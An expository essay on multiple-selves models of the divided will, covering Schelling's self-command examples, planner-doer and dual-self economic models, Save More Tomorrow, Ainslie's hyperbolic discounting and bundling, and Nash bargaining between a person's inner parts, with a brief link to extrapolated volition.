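# Bargaining between the parts of one person: multiple-selves models and the extrapolation of a divided will

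## What it means to treat a divided person as several agents

Multiple-selves models describe one person as a group of agents who want different things and share a single life. Economists use them to explain why people save too little, break their resolutions and pay to keep temptations out of reach. Philosophers use them to ask what a person divided in this way has reason to do. If the mathematics of bargaining, which economists developed for dealings between separate people, also applies to the agents inside one person, those agents might reach a settlement, and some settlements would be fairer than others.

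In *The intimate contest for self-command* (1980), Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked mostly on bargaining and conflict, gives an often-retold illustration from his childhood. He saw a film about Admiral Byrd's Antarctic expedition and learned that the young Byrd had hardened himself by going out in the cold without a coat. Schelling resolved to sleep with one blanket too few. The boy who took the blanket off the bed was warm. A different boy woke in the night, too cold to fetch it, cursed the first one and swore to put it back the next day. At the next bedtime the warm boy was in charge again, still thinking of Antarctica, and he took the blanket off.

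Economists call this time inconsistency. A person prefers one option for a future occasion and then, with no new information, prefers another when the occasion arrives. He and Zhou (2021) write in *Who Are I* that the plan that is best for a person today may not be best for the same person later. The boy's change of mind on the first night may not qualify, because he may simply have misjudged how cold he would get. After a week he knew, and his preference still changed between bedtime and the small hours. By evening it had always changed back, despite the resolution he had made in the dark.

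One explanation is that a reward becomes more attractive as it gets closer. In *First Person Plural*, the psychologist Bloom (2008) imagines a dieting self with a steady strength of 5 out of 10 and a cake-eating self that starts at 2. As the cake gets closer, the cake-eating self grows stronger, and at 6 it takes over. Schelling doubted that a taste for the present could explain every such case. Someone who scratches his hives, knowing that he will regret it, would need a discount rate of 100 per cent per hour or per minute. And a man who resolves in December to run three miles before breakfast may not be far-sighted. He may have forgotten how unpleasant it is to spend half an hour gasping for breath, so if he later changes his mind, the reversal alone doesn't show which preference was mistaken.

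In these models, the warm boy and the cold boy are sub-agents, or parts. A sub-agent is a component of a person that a model treats as having its own preferences and some influence over what the person does. The cold boy barely qualifies because, although his preferences are clear, he cannot reach the blanket and no longer holds his resolutions by nightfall. Some theorists instead divide a person between one hour and the next, others between a far-sighted planner and a series of short-sighted doers, and others between moral convictions.

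### Selves that take turns and commitments held together

The smoker is the standard case of division over time. Schelling describes a man who grinds his cigarettes down the waste disposal, vowing never again to risk leaving his children fatherless, and three hours later is out looking for an open shop. Whichever self is in command at a given time controls the whole body. The other can only make arrangements beforehand or repent afterwards, and because the two are never present together, they have no mediator to carry offers between them.

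Other people are divided at a single moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of Kay, who could take a six-day beach holiday with her children or a two-month course in oil painting. Neither is better for her, but they are not equally good either. If they were, adding a seventh day at the beach would make the holiday the better option, and for Kay it does not. Philosophers call such options incommensurable. The encyclopedia treats Kay as one agent, but we could go further and see two parts in her: a mother who wants to be there while the children are young and a painter who wants to find out how good she could become, each with an ideal of the person Kay should be. *The prisoners may be in two minds* takes that step for people in general. Unlike models in which preferences vary over time, its model has several selves existing at once in each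 person. It also offers an explanation of why the wording of a problem can change a decision. If the selves could settle into several stable patterns, two descriptions of the same choice may lead them into different ones.

A person whose values conflict at one moment can also make a series of choices that turns out badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from the philosopher John Broome, in which God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac on a mountain. If submission to God and the life of a son can't be weighed on a common scale, Abraham may reasonably set out. At the foot of the mountain he may just as reasonably turn back, since saving Isaac is still no worse than obeying. But by then he has badly damaged his son's trust, so the outcome is worse than if he had refused at the start, even though his values never changed.

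From outside, Abraham looks much like the smoker, but the remedies differ. Locking the cigarettes away helps the smoker because he knows what he wants when he does it. Kay has no such moment, because she holds both ideals whenever she might choose to restrict her later choices.

A person's preferences can change from one hour to the next without conflict. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, gives the example of a man who is a warrior by day and a romantic by night. In battle he has no appetite for romance, but he does not despise it and can make arrangements for the evening. Schelling writes of such ordinary cases that "There can be competition but there is no conflict." To identify conflict, he looks at what a person does now about a preference that he expects to have later. Someone who expects to want to watch tonight's film might book a hotel room with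 a television to accommodate that preference, or ask for a room without one to defeat it.

Decision theory handles competition well, as if a manager stood above the passing moods and divided time and money fairly among them. Where values conflict, Schelling finds no manager, only a succession of selves, at least some of whom have strong preferences about what happens while another is in command. Their demands can be lopsided. His nicotine addict wants only to smoke during his own hours, while the self who cares about health wants no smoking at any hour.

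Schelling had alternating selves in mind, but the distinction also applies to commitments that a person holds at the same time. The part of Kay that is a mother and the part that is a painter compete for one summer, but each accepts that the other has a claim to it. A manager could serve both if they had a common measure of value, but they have none. Abraham's conflict is harder because each of his commitments requires him to refuse the other outright. Someone whose moods merely compete for a budget needs good planning. Bargaining is more useful when the parts want to control each other's time, or when they are willing to share but have no common measure for dividing what they share.

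### Three claims that the models run together

Talk of several selves can mean that people behave as if they were several agents, that a person literally contains several agents, or that a person's parts have claims on one another, so that one part could wrong another or owe it something. Evidence for any one of these ideas gives little support to the other two.

The claim that a person can be treated as if he were several agents rests on the tactics people use on themselves. Parents tie mittens on a child who scratches in its sleep, and an adult with hives can do the same to his own hands. People also put the alarm clock across the room. Schelling took such habits to show that managing oneself is often like managing someone else, and he disclaimed any deeper theory of the self. For this purpose, a model of several agents need only predict and explain what people do.

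By 1982 Schelling still insisted only on "as if" when pressed, but he wondered whether there was any reason to exclude the literal possibility. He speculated that a reversible lobotomy, if surgeons could perform one, might let a person alternate between two personalities, and that ordinary changes in body chemistry perhaps do something similar on a smaller scale. Jamison and Wegener (2010), in *Multiple selves in intertemporal choice*, claim that people consider their future selves to be truly separate persons, and that choices over time are quite literally strategic interactions between agents. They cite neuroscientific work in which the brain systems that people use to think about other minds resemble those they use to imagine their own future. This suggests something about how people picture the future, but it doesn't show that the person they picture is someone else, since people can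 use the same mental machinery to think about two different sorts of thing.

Bloom defends a middle position, that a brain gives rise to selves that last and make plans, but to more than one of them. He concedes that this feels wrong. If he learned that someone would torture him tomorrow morning, he would feel terror, not sympathy for a different self who will be in his body by then. It is easier to think of the person one will be in twenty years as a different self, which may be one reason young people save so little for old age. Two philosophers try to account for the whole person as well as the parts. Roelofs, in *You are both one self and many selves*, distinguishes the personas, which can be many and in conflict, from the single substrate of mental processes in which the conflict occurs. Gold (2013), in *Team Reasoning, Framing, and Self-Control*, objects to the view that only momentary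 agents exist, because it reduces self-control to the present self's attempts to change the incentives or options of later selves. She draws on theories in which a team can be an agent alongside its members. On such an account, a person who has parts can still act as one agent over time.

It is easy to miss the step from saying that a person chooses as if he were several selves to making moral claims about those selves. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) begin with the modest thesis that someone who gives extra weight to the present chooses as if he consisted of a series of selves, one for each period, with conflicting interests. They then ask which course would be best for the person overall, and answer by giving every self equal weight. Each self's best feasible outcome scores 1, its worst scores 0, and the person's welfare is the sum of the selves'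 scores.

Suppose a person has a fixed stock of food to eat over three periods, gets satisfaction in proportion to the amount eaten, and counts all later satisfaction at half the value of present satisfaction. Suppose also, as Peitler and Schlag do for a benchmark, that no self cares what earlier selves ate. If the person eats everything in the first period, Self 1 scores 1 and the others score nothing. If he eats everything in the third, Self 3 scores 1, and Selves 1 and 2 score a half each for looking forward to it, which makes 2. Adding the scores with equal weight therefore favours waiting. In their general model too, the method recommends consumption that rises over the course of a life, and they leave open whether the assumption about the past is plausible. Giving the selves equal weight is a different kind of assumption. It is a judgement about whose satisfaction counts, not a description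 of how the person behaves, so no observation of his choices could confirm it.

A fair bargain between the parts depends on that last kind of claim. Literal plurality is not enough to establish it, because a tapeworm is a second organism and nobody owes it a say in the host's plans. Literal plurality may not be necessary either, since Kay might feel obliged to take both of her ideals into account without believing that either is a person.

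### The elements of a bargain

A bargaining problem consists of a set of feasible outcomes, the utility each party attaches to each outcome, and a disagreement point, meaning the utilities the parties get if they fail to agree. Suppose a guitar is worth £100 to its owner and £160 to a buyer. The feasible outcomes are the possible prices. At a price p, the seller gains p − 100 and the buyer gains 160 − p, and without a sale both gain nothing. Every price between £100 and £160 lies on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes from which neither party can do better without the other doing worse, so efficiency alone does not determine the price.

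The best-known rule for picking one is the Nash solution, which *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) defines as the feasible point that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. Here the product (p − 100)(160 − p) is largest at £130. If a second buyer offers £120, the seller's gain from dealing with the first buyer becomes p − 120, and the solution rises to £140. It rises only because the seller would now do better if the talks failed, since both parties value the guitar as they did before.

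The boy's bedroom fits the same form, with invented numbers. The warm boy values a night without the blanket at 10 and a night under it at 0, and the cold boy's values are the reverse. A third option is to leave the blanket folded at the foot of the bed within reach, which the warm boy rates at 6 and the cold boy at 8. If disagreement means that things go on as they are, the disagreement point is 10 for the warm boy and 0 for the cold boy, and no bargain is possible because the warm boy already has everything he wants. But if the cold boy can bring himself to get up and fetch the blanket, ruining both the training and the sleep, disagreement leaves the warm boy with 2 and the cold boy with 3. The folded blanket then gives them gains of 4 and 5, with a product of 20. Alternating nights with and without the blanket averages 5 each, for gains of 3 and 2 and a product of 6. The Nash solution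 is therefore the folded blanket. Rescaling either boy's values doesn't change this, which helps when nobody knows how to compare the warm boy's ambition with the cold boy's misery.

### What a person would want on reflection

People do not always ask for what they want. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man called Fred who asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would not help him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they knew more, thought better and were more the person they wished to be. The essay proposes that a very powerful AI should start from humanity's extrapolated volition, so far as people's wishes cohere. However, even a single person's wishes may not cohere.

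Yudkowsky names two ways an extrapolation can go badly. Muddle is self-contradiction. For example, you would not want a banana if you had one, but would complain that you wanted one if you didn't. Spread is unpredictability, as when the best anyone can predict is a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. You can be muddled and still perfectly predictable, since others may know in advance that you will be dissatisfied either way.

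Extrapolation would resolve some inner conflicts. If the boy learned that a cold bed does nothing to prepare anyone for the Antarctic, the warm boy would lose his reason for removing the blanket, though Schelling still did not know as a grown man whether it would have helped. Other conflicts would end because the person would grow and reject what one part wants. Fred, for example, would repudiate his wish to kill a man named Steve if his hatred faded. Kay's conflict is harder to resolve, since she may already know exactly how the holiday and the course would go. Asking what she would want if she were more the person she wished to be does not help either, because the mother and the painter in her want her to become different people. Yudkowsky holds that every human being is inconsistent under reflection to some degree, and notes that doubt about what kind of person to become may affect hundreds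 or millions of other decisions. Kay's volition has spread if, on reflection, she would sometimes settle on painting and sometimes on her children, and it is muddled if she would reproach herself whichever she chose.

When reflection leaves such a conflict unresolved, a bargain between the parts might count as what the person wants. Each part prefers the bargain to continued conflict, and no outsider has to decide which ideal is better. But Kay might not recognise three days at the beach and a month of painting as what she wanted all along, whereas Fred would recognise the diamond when he opened box B. The guitar example raises another worry. A second buyer can properly raise a price, but it is less clear why what Kay wants should change because one part of her has become able to cause more trouble than the other.

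## The planner and the doers

For many years savers put money into Christmas clubs, which paid no interest, even though ordinary savings accounts did. Standard economic theory implies that consumers can't gain by restricting their own choices, but the economists Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin concluded that these savers wanted help controlling themselves. In the late 1970s they proposed a model of a person as both controller and controlled, which they published in 1981. Embrey's *A Review of Economic Dual-Self Modelling* (2019) counts it as the first dual-self model in economics.

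*An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Shefrin and Thaler 1978, working-paper version) divides a life into periods and puts one doer in charge of each. The doer in period t decides how much to spend, c, and gets satisfaction Z(c) from it. More spending always brings more satisfaction, though each extra unit adds less than the one before. Each doer cares only about its own period. A single planner has utility V(Z₁, Z₂, ..., Z_T), which depends on the satisfaction of all the doers, but the planner never spends anything. All the doers draw on one lifetime budget, so whatever one spends is unavailable to the others.

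The economist Robert Strotz had earlier compared a person over time to a family of brothers. The eldest controls the income from an estate, and each year he dies and the next takes over. Strotz's brothers have some concern for one another, but nobody supervises them. Shefrin and Thaler made the doers completely selfish, mainly to keep the mathematics simple, and added a planner to supervise them. In their model, a person has both the planner's and the doer's preferences at the moment he reaches for his wallet, unlike Schelling's smoker, who wants different things at different hours.

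### Rules and guilt

Suppose a person has 120 to spend over two periods, with a different doer in charge of each. Each doer's satisfaction is the square root of what it spends, and the planner wants to maximize the sum of their satisfaction. The planner's best plan is to spend 60 in each period, for a total satisfaction of about 15.5. If nobody restrains the first doer, it spends all 120, and total satisfaction is about 11.

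The planner can limit the doer's options by imposing a rule. An annuity that pays 60 in each period would be enough, provided the first doer can't borrow against the second payment. Such a rule leaves the doers free to enjoy whatever they spend. Its drawbacks are fees, lost interest and, above all, inflexibility. If the boiler breaks in the first period, the annuity still pays only 60, and a rule that allowed for every such emergency would be hard to write and open to abuse.

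Alternatively, the planner can leave the money within reach and make spending it less pleasant. Shefrin and Thaler's example is guilt. They assume that a planner can't make a doer content with less, because whatever weakens the wish for another unit also lowers the doer's total satisfaction. Suppose that guilt subtracts a fixed amount of satisfaction for every unit spent. Enough guilt to stop the first doer at 60 removes half of its satisfaction, and the total comes to 11.6, hardly better than with no control. The planner does best by increasing the guilt until the first doer stops at 24, which leaves 96 for the second doer to spend without guilt. The total is then 12.2. An even split of only 75 would be worth the same, so the planner would pay up to 45 of the 120 for a rule that enforced an even split. The interest lost on a Christmas club is small by comparison.

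Firms face a similar choice. Shefrin and Thaler describe a bank owner who decides on loans by combining a credit score with a personal interview, which is worth the time it takes. He then hires an employee who is just as good a judge of borrowers. Because the employee doesn't keep the profits, he may become careless or dishonest, and the owner may do better to drop the interview and lend by the score alone. Or the owner may allow the employee discretion only over applicants whose scores are near the cut-off. People restrict themselves similarly when they make it a rule to borrow only for a house or a car.

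Such rules could explain some otherwise odd behaviour. Shefrin and Thaler mention students who turned down subsidised loans at 3 per cent, although they could have put the money in a savings account at a profit. Other people borrowed against their savings, at a higher rate than the savings earned, instead of withdrawing the money. A dislike of debt would explain the students' choice just as well. The savers are better evidence for the model because they went into debt, apparently to protect a balance they didn't trust themselves to rebuild.

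The planner can't adopt even a good rule without the cooperation of whichever doer is in charge that day. Shefrin and Thaler therefore recommend making a rule attractive at the start, which is the closest their model comes to a negotiation. Some Christmas clubs did this by offering a free gift to anyone who joined.

### What self-control costs

Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, give a more general model of the cost of restraint, which need not be guilt. A patient long-run self faces a new short-run self in every period. The two agree about what is enjoyable within a period, but the short-run self ignores everything after it. The long-run self moves first and chooses how far to alter the short-run self's preferences, at some cost to both. The short-run self then does whatever it now likes best. In the simplest version, the cost is proportional to the difference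 in enjoyment between the most tempting option available and the option taken. Because the long-run self can predict the response, the game reduces to a single person maximising lifetime enjoyment minus the cost of control.

Suppose the person again has 120 to spend, but now loses one further unit of enjoyment to effort for every unit the first doer gives up. The best plan is now 96 in the first period and 24 in the second, the reverse of the split that guilt produced, though the planner's goal hasn't changed. Guilt applied to every unit the first doer spent, so the planner kept that spending low. Effort grows with the amount of temptation resisted, so here the planner saves effort by giving way to most of it. Someone who saw only the spending might take one of these people for a miser and the other for a spendthrift, though both planners would have preferred to spend 60 in each period.

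Avoiding a temptation is often easier than resisting it. Fudenberg and Levine imagine a person who visits a bank and later a nightclub. Nothing is for sale at the bank, so the short-run self doesn't mind how much cash the person withdraws, and the long-run self can take out only the amount it wants spent. At the nightclub the short-run self spends it all, and the person ends up saving as much as someone with no self-control problem. If the person unexpectedly receives a small sum in cash at the club, he spends that too, but he would save most of it if it arrived in his bank account.

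Fudenberg and Levine use this difference to explain a puzzle about risk. Many people refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105. In the standard theory, someone who refused that bet at every level of wealth up to $350,000 would also, with $340,000, refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or winning $635,670. Hardly anyone would refuse the second bet. In Fudenberg and Levine's model, a person with $300 in his pocket and $300,000 in wealth can refuse the small bet and accept the large one, because he judges the small bet against his pocket money and the large one against his wealth.

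The doers' complete short-sightedness causes a problem, however. In *Timing and Self-Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2012) show that the standard model is too sensitive to the timing of decisions, and even to extra periods in which nothing happens. A doer who lives for one minute has no interest in a cake that will arrive in two, so dividing time more finely can make a temptation disappear. The problem goes away if doers care a little about what comes next, but then they have some foresight too and differ from the planner only in degree.

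### A planner with no tastes of its own

A planner that holds the far-sighted view and also decides how much each part gets is both a claimant and a judge. Liu, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2025) separate these roles in *Allocation among multiple selves*. Their model has an impulsive part called Hot, a more sensible part called Cold, and a central executive called Ego. Ego has no tastes in goods and cares only about how satisfied Hot and Cold are. It can act only by dividing resources between them, which may be money, time or attention.

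Suppose the person has 120 to spend on chocolate and ordinary goods. In proportions taken from Liu and colleagues' example, Hot would like to spend 84 on chocolate and 36 on ordinary goods, and Cold would like to spend 48 and 72. Each benefits from everything the other buys, since they share a body. If Ego gives them 60 each, Hot spends it all on chocolate, because 60 is less than the 84 it wants, and Cold spends it all on ordinary goods, because 60 is less than 72. Each likes both goods but can leave the other to buy the one it values less. Liu and colleagues had expected the two parts to moderate each other or have no effect on each other, but in the model they become more extreme.

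Ego never satisfies one part completely, even when it could. With a budget of 84 or more, Hot could buy all the chocolate it wants and enough ordinary goods to bring the total to its favourite mixture. But at that mixture, moving a little money from chocolate to ordinary goods barely reduces Hot's satisfaction, which changes very little near its peak, while Cold makes a real gain. The same argument applies in reverse at Cold's favourite. Ego therefore settles somewhere in between, where neither part gets its favourite mixture and both specialise. This holds for any smooth measure of welfare that rises with the satisfaction of both, even if Ego weighs them unequally.

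In an appendix, Liu and colleagues connect the model to the Nash solution. If Ego measures each part's gain from a baseline and maximises the sum of the logarithms of the gains, it also maximises their product. Ego therefore picks the Nash solution, with the baseline as the disagreement point. In the chocolate example, if the baseline is zero satisfaction for both parts, the person spends 66 on chocolate and 54 on ordinary goods.

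A hierarchy can therefore reach the same division as a bargain. But Hot and Cold make no offers and cannot refuse Ego's division, and the baseline matters only if Ego's measure of welfare includes it. The model does change the standing of the far-sighted view, because Cold is one of two claimants. If Ego adopted Cold's preferences, the model would reduce to the ordinary theory of a single consumer with Cold's tastes.

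### Saving more tomorrow

Thaler later worked with the economist Shlomo Benartzi on a pension scheme for people who want to save but keep putting it off. Under the scheme, described in *Save More Tomorrow* (Thaler and Benartzi, 2001), employees agree, well before their next pay rise, to put part of each future rise into their retirement account. Their contribution rate then goes up with every rise until it reaches a maximum or they leave the scheme, which they can do at any time. In planner-doer terms, today's doer gives up nothing by signing up, and later doers don't see their take-home pay fall.

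A midsize manufacturing company first tried the scheme in 1998. It offered its 315 eligible employees a meeting with an investment consultant, and 286 accepted. Only 79 took his advice on how much to save, even though he usually limited the recommended increase to 5 percentage points. He offered the other 207 Save More Tomorrow, which would raise their saving rate by 3 points at each annual pay rise, and 162 joined. Over 28 months, their average saving rate went from 3.5 per cent of pay to 6.5 after the first pay rise, 9.4 after the second and 11.6 after the third. The average rate among employees who had taken the consultant's advice went from 4.4 to 9.1 per cent and then slipped to 8.7. Benartzi and Thaler (2013), in *Behavioral Economics and the Retirement Savings Crisis*, put the rate for those who joined at 13.6 per cent after just under four years.

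These are large increases, but employees chose whether to join the scheme rather than being assigned at random, and the figures cover only those who stayed with the company throughout. The figures also measure only what went into the account, not how much a worker kept there after changing jobs or whether he borrowed more in the meantime.

Earlier research on whether pension saving replaces other saving had mixed results. Shefrin and Thaler discuss a 1965 study by Philip Cagan, who found that families with pensions also saved more in other ways. Alicia Munnell reanalysed the data with a different measure of saving and found no significant effect in either direction. Her later study of men over 45 found that pensions displaced more of their other saving. These studies don't settle the question, partly because people who like saving may look for employers who offer pensions.

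The higher rates last largely because of inertia, which the designers had counted on. Before the third pay rise, 33 of the 162 had dropped out of Save More Tomorrow, but they only stopped further increases and didn't go back to their old rates. Inertia can also keep saving low. Thaler and Benartzi cite a firm where participation in the pension plan rose from 49 to 86 per cent after it began enrolling new workers automatically. Most of the new members stayed at the default rate of 3 per cent, including many who would otherwise have chosen to save more. According to Chicago Booth's *Behavioral Economics and the Retirement Savings Crisis*, about three-quarters of automatic plans start at that rate, and employees can remain for years at a rate that is too low. Since people tend to stay at the rate they are given, staying is weak evidence that they approve of it.

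Surveys measure approval more directly. Thaler and Benartzi report that two-thirds of one group of pension-plan members said they saved too little. About a third of those members intended to save more within a few months, but four months later 86 per cent of those who intended to had changed nothing. In *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, Shefrin (2025) argues that three decades of evidence fit an account with a deliberate system and an impulsive one better than they fit models in which rational successive selves play a game against one another. Shefrin helped to found the approach he is defending. Even if he is right about how people decide, his argument does not settle which system should prevail when the two disagree.

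### Should the planner have authority?

Shefrin and Thaler imagine a man who at three in the afternoon wants fish for dinner, but at dinner time wants meat. If he shops at three and knows his preference will change, he has no reason to buy fish unless he regards the afternoon preference as the right one. Another man always orders too much in restaurants because he is hungry and can smell the kitchen. Unlike the first man, he judges that his appetite biases his choice, so it would be sensible for him to phone in his order at three to correct for it. Embrey points out that a theory describing several ways of deciding gives advice only once someone has stipulated which of them ought to apply.

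The main reason to side with the planner is that it takes every period into account. If the first doer spends all 120, the second gets nothing, which the planner counts as a loss and the first doer does not. The planner also counts the first doer's satisfaction, which guilt reduces, so it has a reason to use no more guilt than the plan requires. Opposition to the planner is also narrow, because no doer minds what it arranges for the others. The surveys seem to support the planner too, though a person filling in a questionnaire isn't buying anything at that moment, so his doer has no reason to object to an answer in favour of saving.

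But a planner who counts every period can still weight them unfairly, because V can be any function that rises with each doer's satisfaction. If the planner gives the second doer three times the weight of the first, the best division of the 120 is 12 and 108. Over a longer life, a planner strongly biased towards late periods would keep most of the doers poor so that the last few could be rich.

A true miser goes further, since he wants his balance to grow and may never spend it on anyone. Strictly, the model has no place for him, because its planner cares only about the doers' satisfaction. From the inside, though, he may be hard to tell from a planner, because he is patient, keeps his rules and experiences the wish to buy a decent coat as a temptation. One technique Shefrin and Thaler list is to persuade the doer that saving is good in itself, and a person who comes to believe this may go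 on saving long after he has enough. Similarly, a dieter may start weighing his food for his health and find that he can't stop when his health no longer requires it. In such cases, the doer who wants a proper dinner may be closer to what is good for the whole person.

A defender of the planner could reply that the miser and the obsessive dieter have bad planners, and that only a planner with reasonable weights deserves authority. That seems right, but then its authority comes from the weights, and the model doesn't specify which weights are reasonable. We can't infer the planner's weights from the person's behaviour either, because a planner who wanted 60 and 60 could end up with 24 and 96 or with 96 and 24, depending on how self-control works in that person. Better information would correct some planners, such as Schelling's December runner, who had forgotten how unpleasant running is,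 but it might not correct a miser who already knows what his money could buy.

The hierarchy works best for someone like the man in the restaurant, who has one settled view of his life and an appetite he regards as a nuisance. It can't resolve Kay's choice between the beach and the painting course. The mother and the painter in her both look ahead over her whole life, so she has, in effect, two planners who disagree about V.

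## Bargaining between successive selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie describes a person as a succession of selves, each patient about distant choices and impatient about the one it faces now. His theory has no separate planner, because every self is a planner towards later choices and a doer towards the present one. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, points out that one motive can play both parts at the same time. A man's wish to have an affair is a temptation that threatens his long-term relationships, but it also has to restrain his urge to rush things. Since no self has authority over the rest, Ainslie thinks they can keep to a plan only by reaching something like a truce.

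### Why preferences reverse

Ainslie starts from a formula for the present value of a delayed reward, V = A/(1 + kD), where A is the reward's value if received immediately, D is the delay and k is the person's degree of impatience. Value falls roughly in inverse proportion to delay, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting.

Suppose k = 1 and a person can choose between a reward of 50 and a reward of 100 that arrives 1.5 periods later. When the small reward is available immediately, it is worth 50 and the large one is worth 100/2.5, or 40, so he takes the small one. Five periods earlier, the small reward was worth 50/6, or 8.3, and the large one 100/7.5, or 13.3, so he intended to wait. His preference changes half a period before the small reward arrives, although he has learned nothing about either reward in the meantime.

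Standard economic theory uses exponential discounting, in which a reward loses the same proportion of its value for every period of delay. Someone who discounts by 40 per cent a period also takes the small reward when it is available, because he values it at 50 and the larger, later one at 46. He already preferred the small reward five periods earlier, by 3.9 to 3.6, so his impatience doesn't make him change his mind.

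Ainslie has tested the reversal by asking rooms full of people to choose between two cheques, and Scott-Kakures quotes the result in a review of Ainslie's book *Breakdown of Will*. When the choice is between $100 now and $200 in three years, more than half usually take the $100. When it is between $100 in six years and $200 in nine, virtually everyone takes the $200. A show of hands about hypothetical cheques is weak evidence, but experimenters have found similar reversals in pigeons, and evidence from auctions designed to stop people from misstating their preferences also favours the hyperbolic curve.

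Some economists think that people give in only because a reward within reach arouses an appetite or an emotion. Ainslie replies that preferences can reverse when neither reward is within reach. People who preferred $50 in one year to $100 in three often did not prefer $50 in four years to $100 in six. Putting off a dull job is also giving in, and it is hardly arousing. But in a later article, *Willpower with and without effort*, Ainslie accepts that people tend not to show the curve when an offer sounds like financial planning, and suggests that their culture has prepared them for such choices.

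### Taking choices together

Suppose that the same choice recurs every five periods, and that the person decides this one and the next three together. The four small rewards are now worth 50, 8.3, 4.5 and 3.1 to him, about 66 in all. The four large ones are worth 40, 13.3, 8 and 5.7, about 67, so he prefers to wait, although he is no less impatient than before. With only three choices, the small rewards would still have been worth more, 63 to 61.

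Ainslie calls this bundling. It works because a hyperbolic curve is steep at first and then flattens out, so distant rewards keep enough value for their sum to affect the choice. Exponential discounting shrinks both rewards in each distant choice by the same proportion, so the man who discounts by 40 per cent a period would prefer the small rewards however many choices he took together.

Many economists use a compromise between the two curves, called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which David Laibson introduced to explain impulsiveness. Any reward that isn't immediate loses a fixed fraction of its value and is then discounted exponentially. Suppose a person counts every delayed reward at 40 per cent of its value and discounts no further. The large reward is again worth 40 against 50, but bundling just two choices reverses the preference, by 80 to 70. Ainslie concedes that bundling can work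 on such a curve if the person is already patient about everything except the immediate present. He thinks a theory of self-control has to explain this patience, because people are born with steep discount curves and have to learn to be prudent. He may be right, but since bundling can also work on Laibson's curve, a successful bundling experiment is clearer evidence against exponential discounting than against Laibson's version.

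Bundling has a loophole. The person could take the small reward now and wait for the large one on the next three occasions. That plan is worth 77, more than either of the others. Scott-Kakures illustrates the problem with the writer John Cheever, who recorded in his journals that he woke at three in the morning disgusted by drink and reached for the whiskey bottle each noon. Even at noon Cheever may have preferred a sober future to a drunken one, but he most wanted a drink that day and a sober future after it.

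### Each choice as a test case

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two prisoners does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither informed than if both did. A self is in much the same position with its successors. Over the four choices, it does best, at 77, by taking the small reward while its successors all wait for the large ones. The outcome is worth 67 if every self waits, 66 if none does, and only 56 if the first self waits while all the others give in.

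When two people play this game repeatedly, each can answer a betrayal with another, and this threat may keep both cooperating. Ainslie argues that a different threat works between selves. If today's self gives in, tomorrow's self will see that the plan has failed once, expect it to fail again and find little point in waiting. Today's choice therefore becomes a test case for later ones. He calls this recursive self-prediction, because a person's prediction of his own behaviour affects what he does. A recovering alcoholic refuses a single drink because drinking it would damage her belief that she will stay sober, and without that belief she has little reason not to get drunk tonight.

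A personal rule turns each choice into a test case in this way. How much the rule helps depends on how strongly the person connects one choice with the next. In the example, giving in now gains 10, and the difference between waiting and giving in on the other three occasions is worth 11 to the present self. The present self will wait only if doing so raises the chance that the others will wait by more than 90 percentage points. If the series has ten choices, the difference on the other nine is worth almost 20, and a rise of about 51 points is enough. This may be why people attach their resolutions to something as large as their character. Someone who thinks he is not the kind of person who cheats a friend stands to lose a great deal by cheating one even once.

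Ainslie supports this part of the theory with a thought experiment published with John Monterosso. A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette, and an angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. Refusing the cigarette then seems pointless. If the angel tells her instead that she will never smoke again after today, the cigarette seems harmless. She has a reason to refuse only when her future smoking is in doubt, so Ainslie infers that today's choice matters to her as a precedent. The argument leaves out any reason that concerns today alone. If she had promised her daughter a day without smoking, she would have a reason to refuse whatever the angel said.

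A person under temptation can usually find a reason to make an exception. An alcoholic may decide that a drink on New Year's Eve needn't affect the rest of the year. But she could then say the same of her birthday, someone else's birthday, or Saturdays. A rule against all drinking holds better than a rule against drinking too much, because she can't easily break it without noticing. Ainslie compares this to the restraint of nations, which haggle over tariffs but treat any use of nuclear weapons as the end of the truce.

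Dieters have no such line, since they must eat something and can always replace one diet with another. Ainslie notes that most smokers and about half of alcoholics eventually quit for good, but only 5 per cent of overweight dieters lose weight for the long term. A clear line probably helps smokers and alcoholics, but these figures can't show how much, because dieters still get hungry after they lose weight.

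The methods of Alcoholics Anonymous fit the theory well in places. The organisation tells members that they are helpless against alcohol, which rules out the small exceptions that other people try to negotiate with themselves. It also asks them to resolve to stay sober for only one day at a time. Ainslie (2013), in *Intertemporal bargaining in addiction*, suggests that this suits someone who has broken so many promises that she can no longer believe a larger one. Acquaro and Sosis, two anthropologists who commented on Ainslie's later article, describe a technique called playing the tape through. A member who craves a drink imagines the whole course of a relapse, from the first sip to the likely hospital bed or arrest, and then imagines staying sober in the same detail. She compares the two futures rather than trying to put the drink out of her mind, and often notices that giving in now would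 make it harder to refuse later.

### Experiments with students, smokers and rats

*Recursive Self-Prediction in Self-Control and its Failure* (Ainslie, 2009) sets two conditions for bundling to produce self-control. The present values of a series of rewards must be roughly additive, and a person's expectation of getting the whole series must depend on his current choice even though nothing physically binds him.

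The psychologists Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested both conditions on undergraduates. They first held an auction to find the smallest immediate sums that the students would prefer to larger sums a week later. One group then chose every week for five weeks. Another group made all five choices in the first week and received the money on the same schedule. Ainslie reports that a much larger proportion of the second group chose the larger sums, and that Kirby and Guastello found the same pattern with slices of pizza.

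The second group had no opportunity to go back on its decision, so its patience supports only the first condition. A third group bears on the second condition. These students chose weekly, but the experimenters told them that their present choice was the best indication of how they would choose every time. They waited more often than the first group and less often than the second. Seeing a choice as a precedent may have made them more patient, though some may have taken the remark as a hint that they ought to wait.

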